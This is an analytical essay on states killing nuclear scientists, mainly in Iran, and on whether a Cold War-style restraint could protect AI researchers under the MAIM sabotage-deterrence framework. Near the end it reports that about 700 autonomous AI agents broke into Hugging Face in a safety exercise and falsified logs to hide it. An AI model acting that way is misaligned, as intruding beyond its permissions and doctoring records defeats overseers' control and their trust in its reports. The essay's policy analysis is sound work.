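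Iran fired missiles at Israel during the war and then hid many of its surviving scientists. Avaz's *Iran nakon izraelskih atentata preostale nuklearne naučnike premjestio na sigurne lokacije*, citing The Telegraph, reports that most of them moved with their families to villas in Tehran or on the northern coast. Other people took over their university teaching. Iran also hanged one of its nuclear scientists, Rouzbeh Vadi, whom it accused of helping Israel find his colleagues.

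The killings resumed when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The opening strikes killed SPND's chairman, Jabal Amelian. A strike in late March or early April killed nine people, including Ali Fouladvand, who ran SPND's research. By then Israel was also attacking junior people, according to *Before winding down the war*, a CNN report by Salem and Shalev (2026). An Israeli security source told them that the targets included laboratory workers and "the ranks that could replace them". On 15 June 2026, Washington and Tehran announced a deal to halt the war, according to AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026).

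### Whether the killings delayed Iran

Israel's ambassador said that the 2025 killings had set Iran back by "quite a number of years", while Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American non-proliferation diplomat, expected less-qualified deputies to finish the job eventually. Which of them is right depends largely on how many people a programme can't do without. Garner writes, without giving a source, that Israeli intelligence believed possibly fewer than 40 people knew how to turn enriched uranium into a weapon. Israel reportedly keeps a list of about 100 surviving scientists. Tobey argues that a nuclear weapons programme needs hundreds of key people, and Georgia Tech notes that thousands more scientists may be at work in Iran. Fourteen deaths would be 35 per cent of a group of 40, but less than 5 per cent of a group of 300 and under 1 per cent of a group of 2,000.

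The best argument for the smaller numbers is that some knowledge can't be written down. Al Majalla cites a 1995 article by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who argued that designing nuclear weapons depends on judgement that people gain through practice and pass on to their successors. If that chain broke for a generation, a country would have to reinvent the weapon. The dead scientists were 60 years old on average, according to Irregular Warfare Initiative, so they had decades of such experience. But the chain would break completely only if nobody had learned from them. Iran had reportedly given each key scientist at least one deputy, and some of its scientists had visited Russian military research institutes in 2024.

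The Georgia Tech researchers conclude from the cases they collected that killing scientists may delay a programme but is unlikely to end it. Their method makes the length of any delay hard to measure. States attack the programmes that frighten them most, which may also be the most advanced and best protected. States usually take other measures too. In Iran these included sanctions, sabotage of equipment and eventually bombing, so no one can say how much of the delay the killings caused.

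Garner writes that turning enriched uranium into a weapon would have taken Iran about a year. In April 2026, after two rounds of killings, the nuclear scholar Nicole Grajewski told Salem and Shalev that Iran could do it within one to two years if the war stopped. A rough comparison of these estimates suggests a delay of no more than a year. But Grajewski was describing a simple bomb, and a warhead small enough for a missile might take much longer.

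### Whether they hardened Iran's resolve

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and the historian Abbas Milani argued that killing scientists "makes reducing the threat of nuclear war harder, not easier" (quoted in The National, 2025). One reason they gave was that it damages the scientific cooperation countries use to manage nuclear risks. Tobey adds that it makes the programme more secretive, gives its government an excuse to keep inspectors away from key staff, and leaves negotiators facing a more hostile opponent.

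The record supports the point about inspectors better than the claim about resolve. In 2011 Abbasi, by then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, told the IAEA to "clear its name" over the killings. He also complained that sanctions documents had listed the scientists' names and addresses. Inspectors have not visited Iran's sites since the summer of 2025, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative, although the bombing would probably have disrupted inspections even without the killings.

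Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in 2015, after the first series of killings. It also offered to dilute its most highly enriched uranium in talks before the war of 2026, months after Israel had killed at least 14 of its scientists. Iran therefore didn't simply harden its position, but its offers don't show whether the killings made its leaders want a bomb more or frightened them into concessions.

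Better evidence about the scientists themselves comes from Danny Citrinowicz, who used to head the Iran branch of Israeli military intelligence. He told The Telegraph that the surviving scientists had seen what happened to their colleagues and were still determined to support the regime. He had no obvious reason to play down the effect of his own country's threats.

### When a scientist is a lawful target

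In war, a state may attack members of the enemy's armed forces whatever their job, so a scientist who holds a military post has no special protection. It may not attack civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting. These rules appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined. According to Just Security, the treaty's core rules on targeting generally bind them anyway as customary law. These rules apply equally to the state that started the war and the state it attacked.

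Lawyers disagree about whether designing a weapon counts as taking a direct part. The International Committee of the Red Cross published guidance in 2009 with three tests, all of which a civilian's act must meet:

1. It is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected property.
2. It causes that harm directly.
3. Its purpose is to help one side in the conflict at the other's expense.

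Weapons research normally fails the second test because the guidance requires the harm to follow in a single causal step. On this view, munitions workers are also civilians whom nobody may attack. But according to a footnote, some of the experts consulted had doubts about extreme cases, such as nuclear scientists in the Second World War.

Michael Schmitt, a legal scholar who took part in those discussions, thinks the importance of a scientist's work should count. In Articles of War's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), he argues that merely possessing a nuclear weapon changes what an enemy can safely do, and that key scientists are indispensable to getting one. Based on public evidence, he leans towards thinking the 2025 attacks were lawful, but says he doesn't have enough facts to be sure. He would still protect someone whose general research happened to help a weapons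 programme.

Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* (2025) argues instead that scientists in nuclear research and development remain civilians, and that killing them deliberately is a war crime. It says their deaths could be lawful only as a side effect of an attack on a military target.

Even Schmitt's reading doesn't easily cover everyone on the Israeli source's list, since a person who might replace a dead scientist is not yet taking part in anything. An attacker also has to weigh the likely deaths of bystanders, such as Saber's son. Because the same law applies to both sides, a reading that permits attacks on Iranian weapons scientists would permit similar attacks on Israeli and American ones in wartime.

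Human rights law forbids arbitrary killing, and in peacetime a state may generally use lethal force only when it has no other way to stop an imminent threat to life. A physicist driving to work poses no such threat. Killing him in another country also violates that country's sovereignty and is murder under its law. The law of war could justify the killings of 2010 to 2020 only if Israel and Iran were already in an armed conflict. Articles of War's *Select IHL Issues Arising from the Israel-Iran Conflict* (2025) raises the question of whether they were in one just before 13 June 2025.

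Tobey expects a government that fears annihilation to set such legal objections aside.

### American and Soviet weapons scientists

The United States and the Soviet Union each employed thousands of weapons scientists, and there appears to be no public record of either country killing the other's. The Georgia Tech article describes no such case either, but it doesn't name all nine national programmes whose scientists were attacked. There may also have been plans that never became public. The plots to abduct CIA officers in Beirut are known only because Kalugin wrote a memoir and Mitrokhin copied KGB files. The KGB also planned to kill American leaders if war came, and similar plans may have covered scientists.

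The years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb, are the most informative. The United States had a monopoly to protect, and the Soviet programme was still young enough that killing a few scientists could have slowed it. The Soviet Union could have retaliated by killing American physicists, many of whom taught at ordinary universities. Fear of retaliation might explain why no American plot from those years is known. Another possible explanation is that American intelligence knew little about the Soviet project. The first Soviet test, in 1949, came as a surprise.

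After that test, killing scientists could no longer keep the bomb from either side. The table compares this rivalry with the other cases, and several entries are matters of judgement.

| Case | Could the state under attack reply in kind? | Did the attacker think a few people irreplaceable? | Did the attacker think the weapon decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan against Heisenberg, 1942–44 | Unlikely | Yes | Yes |
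| Egypt, 1962–63 | Hardly | Yes, the foreign experts | The Mossad's chief did; his successor did not |
| Iran, 2010–20 | Partly, through allied militias | Probably | Yes |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Less than before, though it had missiles | Yes | Yes |
| United States and Soviet Union after 1949 | Yes | Unlikely | Less so, since both had it |

Israel's change of method suggests that Iran's ability to retaliate mattered. From 2010 to 2020, the attackers killed Iranian scientists one at a time, and no government claimed responsibility. By June 2025, according to Georgia Tech, Israel had badly weakened Hamas and Hezbollah, the armed groups expected to retaliate on Iran's behalf, and had destroyed air defences around Tehran. It then killed nine scientists in one night and announced that it had done so. This fits the retaliation model, in which an attacker has less reason to hide when the victim is less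 able to retaliate.

But Israel also had more to fear from the programme by then. Iran had about 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the level needed for a weapon, and the IAEA had found it in breach of its obligations the day before the attack. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu described a threat to "Israel's very survival", as Articles of War's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025) reports. Israel went ahead even though Iran could fire missiles at Israeli cities. This suggests that a government may accept heavy retaliation if it thinks a rival's weapon could destroy it and killing a few people might stop that weapon from being built.

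The American–Soviet case differs from the others in all three respects, so comparing them can't show which mattered most. Still, none of the known campaigns targeted a country that could easily have killed as many of the attacker's own scientists.

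## Whether a similar limit could protect AI researchers and computing sites

The United States and China each employ AI researchers whom the other could target. If the risk to their own scientists helped restrain the superpowers in the Cold War, it could also restrain these two countries. But a government may come to see a rival's advanced AI as Israel saw Iran's nuclear programme, as a weapon that a small group of people is building and that could destroy its country. The best-known plan for restraining an AI race relies on threats to damage computers, and it leaves open what states may do to the people who work on them.

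### What MAIM proposes

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sets out that plan. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that if only one state had it, that state could dominate every other, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that came close, and each state would foresee this and hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in reply.

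Their ladder of possible actions runs from mild to severe:

1. Spying on a rival's AI project, including the work of its scientists.
2. Covert sabotage, sometimes with the help of blackmailed insiders.
3. Open cyberattacks on the project.
4. Physical attacks on data centres, the buildings that house the computers.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

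Covert sabotage is attractive partly because it is easy to hide. A training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, can go wrong for ordinary reasons, so the victim may mistake sabotage for a technical fault.

The ladder includes no attack on researchers. The closest it comes is blackmailing insiders, whom a service would need alive. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. This would protect bystanders, but it would not commit states to sparing the staff. The last step on the ladder could still kill a great many people.

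Something like MAIM might come about without anyone adopting it as policy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls a similar arrangement a "threat of sabotage" regime and says states may end up in one by default. It would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work to know when to act, and could sabotage that work.

### Whether threats of sabotage would work

A threat of this kind needs a red line, meaning an act that will bring a response. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human help. David Abecassis objects in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is the latest point at which a rival could react. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the dangers of advanced AI.) AI improves in small steps, so a state could move towards the line without clearly crossing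 it. Even developers can't predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and a foreign government would have to judge from outside. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, also doubts that states can reliably observe each other's progress. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at things outsiders can watch more easily, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres.

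In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to the critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that most projections allow months or years between a recursion and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Although they have never said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, no rival has taken down the American power grid.

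Abecassis also thinks that sabotage would only delay a project. Developers can return to a saved version of a damaged model, and even Stuxnet, a computer worm built to wreck machinery, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both projects carried on more slowly. He had not yet seen even missile strikes stop AI development in a game. A state that can't stop its rival's project may have to threaten wider punishment to make the rival give up, which raises the risk of war.

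Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, raised a related problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state would lose its AI programme whether it gave in to the threat or ignored it and was attacked, so it might as well continue the programme and hope to keep it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful against a determined rival. It could steer the rival away from the riskiest methods and make it spend money on defences, and a refusal to negotiate would reveal the rival's intentions.

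The dispute about attribution bears most directly on researchers. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a country under nuclear attack knows who launched the missiles, whereas AI could help an attacker imitate another state's methods. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution or retaliation, because sabotage disrupts a project no matter who carries it out.

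They may be right about computers, but their answer doesn't help a researcher whom a foreign state would like to kill. The researcher's safety would depend on that state's fear of being identified, which made KGB chairman Yuri Andropov cancel the Beirut kidnapping in 1978. But services that had spent years sabotaging each other anonymously would be practiced at hiding their part in an attack.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM will slow American AI by at least six months. He gets this by multiplying three probabilities, starting with a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60 per cent likely that China would carry out attacks that caused such a delay, and then 60 per cent likely that the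 United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The figures are one analyst's judgement, and a reader who commented on the review thought the 70 per cent figure was much too high, because ageing party leaders would find the idea outlandish.

### Threats to the people themselves

Delaney's review also puts killing researchers on the ladder. He lists six things China might do, from least to most severe, and "frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers" comes third. He ranks it as more severe than untraceable sabotage of data centres but less severe than missile strikes on them. He drew the list partly from *Superintelligence Strategy* and partly from his own thinking, so the killings seem to be his addition. He expects each step to be much less likely than the one before, but doesn't estimate the likelihood of assassination separately.

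His order makes sense from an attacker's point of view, because a state can deny a murder much more easily than a missile strike. If cyberattacks failed and the attacker still wanted to avoid open war, researchers could become the next target.

An article in Lawfare argues that America's adversaries probably already have detailed lists of the most talented AI experts. Its evidence is the history of killings of weapons scientists, which doesn't show that such lists exist. Even if they do, a list wouldn't show an intention to kill anyone. Andropov, for example, wanted the KGB's directory of CIA people for intelligence work.

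Coercion is probably a more immediate danger than killing. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that a large fraction of the researchers in leading American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and that the Chinese Communist Party exploits people's family and financial ties. Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss pressure on researchers who travel. A state that can get secrets or access from a researcher has a reason to keep him alive, as the KGB had with CIA officers it hoped to recruit. But this protects him only as long as the state thinks he might cooperate.

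Private individuals have long attacked people over technology. *Beyond Misuse*, an article on political violence from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes Theodore Kaczynski, who spent 17 years sending bombs by post to computer scientists, geneticists and airline executives. *‘Existential risk’: AI Panic Getting Out of Hand* reports two more recent attacks, one on the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and one on a person who had expressed support for a data centre. The second attackers left a note reading "No Data Centers."

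These attacks are not evidence of what any state intends, but they would make a limit between states harder to keep. A service could disguise a murder as the work of an extremist, and a government could mistake an extremist's crime for a foreign operation. One of Richard Welch's officers made that kind of mistake in Athens in 1975, when he set out to kill the KGB's resident for Welch's murder, which a Greek group had committed.

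### The case that a limit could carry over

The United States and China both have much to lose from an exchange of killings. Their researchers live at ordinary addresses, publish under their own names and travel to conferences, so neither government could protect them all. Israel, at least by 2025, could attack Iranian scientists with less fear of retaliation in kind. War on the Rocks also links Israel's frequent use of assassination to its hostile neighbours and lack of strategic depth, and neither the United States nor China is in that position.

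"No violence against people" is also the kind of conspicuous limit that Thomas Schelling thought enemies could settle on without negotiating. People can see that a murder violates it without measuring anything, whereas a limit on AI capability would require tests, inspections and a shared definition.

Delaney notes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, while missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted conduct. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms adapt to strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They are defending sabotage, but if norms can change that much, they could also come to permit attacks on researchers.

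The KGB could expel a CIA officer from Moscow instead of hurting him. Sabotage might offer a similar alternative, since a government alarmed by a rival's AI project could damage the project without harming its staff. A reader commenting on Delaney's review adds that sabotage could be a "controlled outlet" for retaliation. Officials who wanted to hit back after an attack could order more cyberattacks, which would make it harder for the hawks among them to argue for anything worse.

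Automation could also protect researchers. At the red line Hendrycks proposes, where MAIM calls for the strongest response, AI systems would be doing the research by themselves, so killing the human staff would delay the project very little. A state that wanted to stop it would have to attack the computers.

### The case against

Most AI researchers lack the diplomatic status that allowed CIA officer Martha Peterson to go home from Moscow in 1977, so a foreign state can arrest them and put them on trial when they visit. The 1978 arrest of the businessman Francis Crawford shows how a private citizen can become a bargaining chip in a dispute between two governments.

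AI researchers also have no intelligence service to speak for them. After Welch's murder, CIA officers met KGB officers to tell them what the CIA would not tolerate. A researcher's employer is usually a company, which has no secret channel to a foreign intelligence service and no lawful way to retaliate. For a similar limit to protect him, his government would have to treat his death as an attack on the state. It might not want to if it were trying to improve relations with the suspected country, as Washington was with Moscow when Freddie Woodruff died in Georgia in 1993.

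Chinese nationals in American laboratories would be especially vulnerable. The restraint between the CIA and the KGB never covered people whom a state regarded as its own traitors. Beijing might see a Chinese citizen who helped build an American superintelligence as a traitor, and might not consider killing him a breach of any limit. A rule that protected only each country's own nationals would leave these researchers out. To cover them, it would have to protect anyone who works on AI, regardless of nationality.

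A rival may also think that a few people are irreplaceable. Lawfare describes the leading experts as a small community. That belief could get someone killed even if it is wrong. American physicists overrated Werner Heisenberg's importance to the German bomb programme, and an armed American agent went to hear him lecture. The danger may be greatest shortly before AI systems can do the research themselves, when the stakes look enormous and human experts still seem necessary.

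A race that seems nearly over would also weaken the fear of retaliation. In the earlier model of restraint, a killing that gained the attacker 2 didn't pay in a long rivalry, because the expected punishment, *p* × *L* × *d*/(1 − *d*), came to 4.5. That assumed an even chance of being identified (*p* = 0.5), a yearly loss (*L*) of 1, and a *d* of 0.9, because the attacker expected to face its rival for many years. Now suppose a state thinks that each year there is an even chance that someone will win the AI race and that the loser will no longer be able to hurt the winner. Its *d* would be about 0.5. The expected punishment is then

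0.5 × 1 × 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5

The gain of 2 is four times as large, so restraint fails.

Neither better detective work nor a quicker response would be enough to restore it. If the rival were certain to identify the killer, the expected punishment would rise only to 1. If the yearly losses began at once, the total would also be 1. The retaliation would have to be more than four times as severe. A government could threaten that much, but the attacker would have to believe the government was willing to start a far more dangerous conflict over the killing of one scientist.

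These numbers depend on whether states expect the race to be decisive. Wildeford and Delaney doubt it. When they wrote, they put China only about six months behind the United States, and they thought it could probably steal an American model if it fell further behind. Delaney says even a superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon on the other side, partly because governments can disconnect the weapons' control systems from outside networks. If the loser could still retaliate after the race, *d* would be closer to its Cold War value. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, which would make the low value of *d* more realistic.

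China's present position offers some reassurance. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A government that expects to catch up has less reason to kill its rival's researchers and more reason to worry about what the rival could later do to its own. These incentives could change if the gap suddenly widened.

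A limit between Washington and Beijing could also fail because of what other states do. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has no other way to compete. Russia would probably also have fewer leading researchers to lose, which means a smaller *L* in the model. If a Russian service killed an American researcher and Washington blamed China, the United States and China might abandon the limit even though both had kept it.

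### Why sabotage needs a separate limit

Sabotage is harder to limit than killing because it is harder to identify. A researcher's death is clear even when the killer is unknown, but a training run can fail because of sabotage, a programming error or a faulty chip. Two governments that both wanted to keep a limit could therefore disagree about whether anyone had broken it.

Sabotage also varies in severity, from slowing a project by a day to corrupting a model or destroying a building, with no obvious place to draw a line. In Schelling's example, enemies could agree more easily to use no gas than to use a little. If states accept some sabotage, each can go slightly further than last time and hope the other will tolerate it.

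An attack on equipment can also harm people. Data centres have staff, and they may share a power supply with a hospital. Remote sites with their own electricity would reduce this danger but not remove it. In 1984 East German soldiers rammed a French liaison team's car, apparently to stop or frighten the team, and killed Philippe Mariotti. A saboteur who accepts a similar risk could break a ban on violence without meaning to kill anyone.

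The model can show when tolerating sabotage would protect researchers. Suppose that, after allowing for any response, sabotage alone would bring the attacker 1.6 of the 2 it hopes to gain. Killing researchers would then add only 0.4, which the attacker should weigh against the expected punishment. The last row below adds *q*, the chance that the state will suffer the same punishment for a killing it didn't commit. All rows use a *d* of 0.5, the value that made restraint fail.

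| Situation | Extra gain from killing | Expected punishment | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No useful sabotage is possible | 2 | 0.5 | No |
| Sabotage would do most of the job | 0.4 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Strong defences make sabotage much less useful | 1.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Sabotage would do most of the job, but false blame is common (*q* = 0.3) | 0.4 | 0.2 | No |

The numbers are invented, but in reality too, a country that secures its data centres may make its researchers more attractive targets. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Killing researchers would be another option, and an attacker could deny it.

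Delaney lists a remedy for those who prefer MAIM to an unchecked race. Governments could decline to give AI projects the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can monitor and disrupt them without using force. But if China can sabotage a laboratory, criminals or a third state may also be able to rob it. An American government would also struggle to explain why it had left the country's most valuable technology open to attack.

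Sabotage could also lead to violence. If each attack only delays the target, a frightened government will be tempted to try more violent ones. Wildeford and Delaney note that an American nuclear policy review in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China couldn't safely assume that Washington would treat an attack on computers as minor. And if saboteurs rely on insiders, the target country will start hunting for traitors among its own researchers, and some of the people it suspects may be innocent.

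Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons because those efforts show a state acting before its rival has the weapon. But while Iran's equipment was being sabotaged, its scientists were also being murdered, and Western intelligence sources attributed the murders to Israel. The sabotage did not prevent the bombing of 2025 either. Iran had little ability to retaliate in kind, so the same sequence is less likely between the United States and China. Still, the Iranian case does not support the idea that a state will leave scientists alone because it can sabotage their machines.

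Sabotage is therefore most likely to protect researchers if both governments treat violence against people separately. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to tell each other which AI projects would provoke sabotage and how severe it would be. In the same talks, states could agree that no project, however alarming, would justify killing its staff. Without that agreement, a state that thought its rival had crossed the red line might reasonably assume that everything connected with the project was a target.

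### Whether Washington and Beijing could keep it

We can't infer how Chinese services would behave from the CIA's history with the KGB. As in the Soviet case, the best evidence would be a plan by either side to kill the other's officer that somebody in authority cancelled for fear of reprisal.

Past talks about AI suggest that China might distrust an American proposal for such a limit. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. A ban on killing researchers might arouse less suspicion, because it would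 restrict neither country's technology.

The two governments can agree on narrow points even when they distrust each other. In November 2024 they agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in an emergency line revived in May 2026, after the American AI company Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model whose ability to break into computer systems alarmed officials in both capitals.

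On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese government used "AI incidents" in its version, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

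By mid-November the channel was apparently not yet working. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that work on the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were establishing a direct channel so either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. The next day, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as "proposed".

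Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the line. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, expected the line to focus on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close.

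A line like this could prevent some false accusations of sabotage. VOA cites a report that nearly 700 autonomous AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. If similar agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would have had good reason to suspect the American government. A prompt warning from Washington might have persuaded it otherwise, especially if the warning came with technical evidence that the Chinese could check.

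Inquiries about deaths would fit less easily into an AI channel. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, sorts the likely incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. The shooting of a researcher in the street belongs in neither group. An office of AI specialists also wouldn't know whether its own country's spies had killed him. The Gavrilov channel linked the CIA and the KGB directly, so each could ask the service it suspected. A question sent through the AI channel would have to reach the intelligence services by some other route, and both governments would have to decide in advance that the channel could be used to ask about suspicious deaths.

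Asking about a ruined training run also has a drawback, because a government would have to admit that the run had failed and perhaps reveal what the project was doing. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. When the KGB asked about a missing officer, the CIA routinely confirmed that he was well and free without saying where he was, but a reply about a computer failure may be useless without technical detail.

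Covert sabotage would do more lasting damage to the channel. A state that secretly attacks its rival's computers will usually deny it when asked. After several such lies, the rival would have little reason to believe the state when it truthfully denied killing a researcher.
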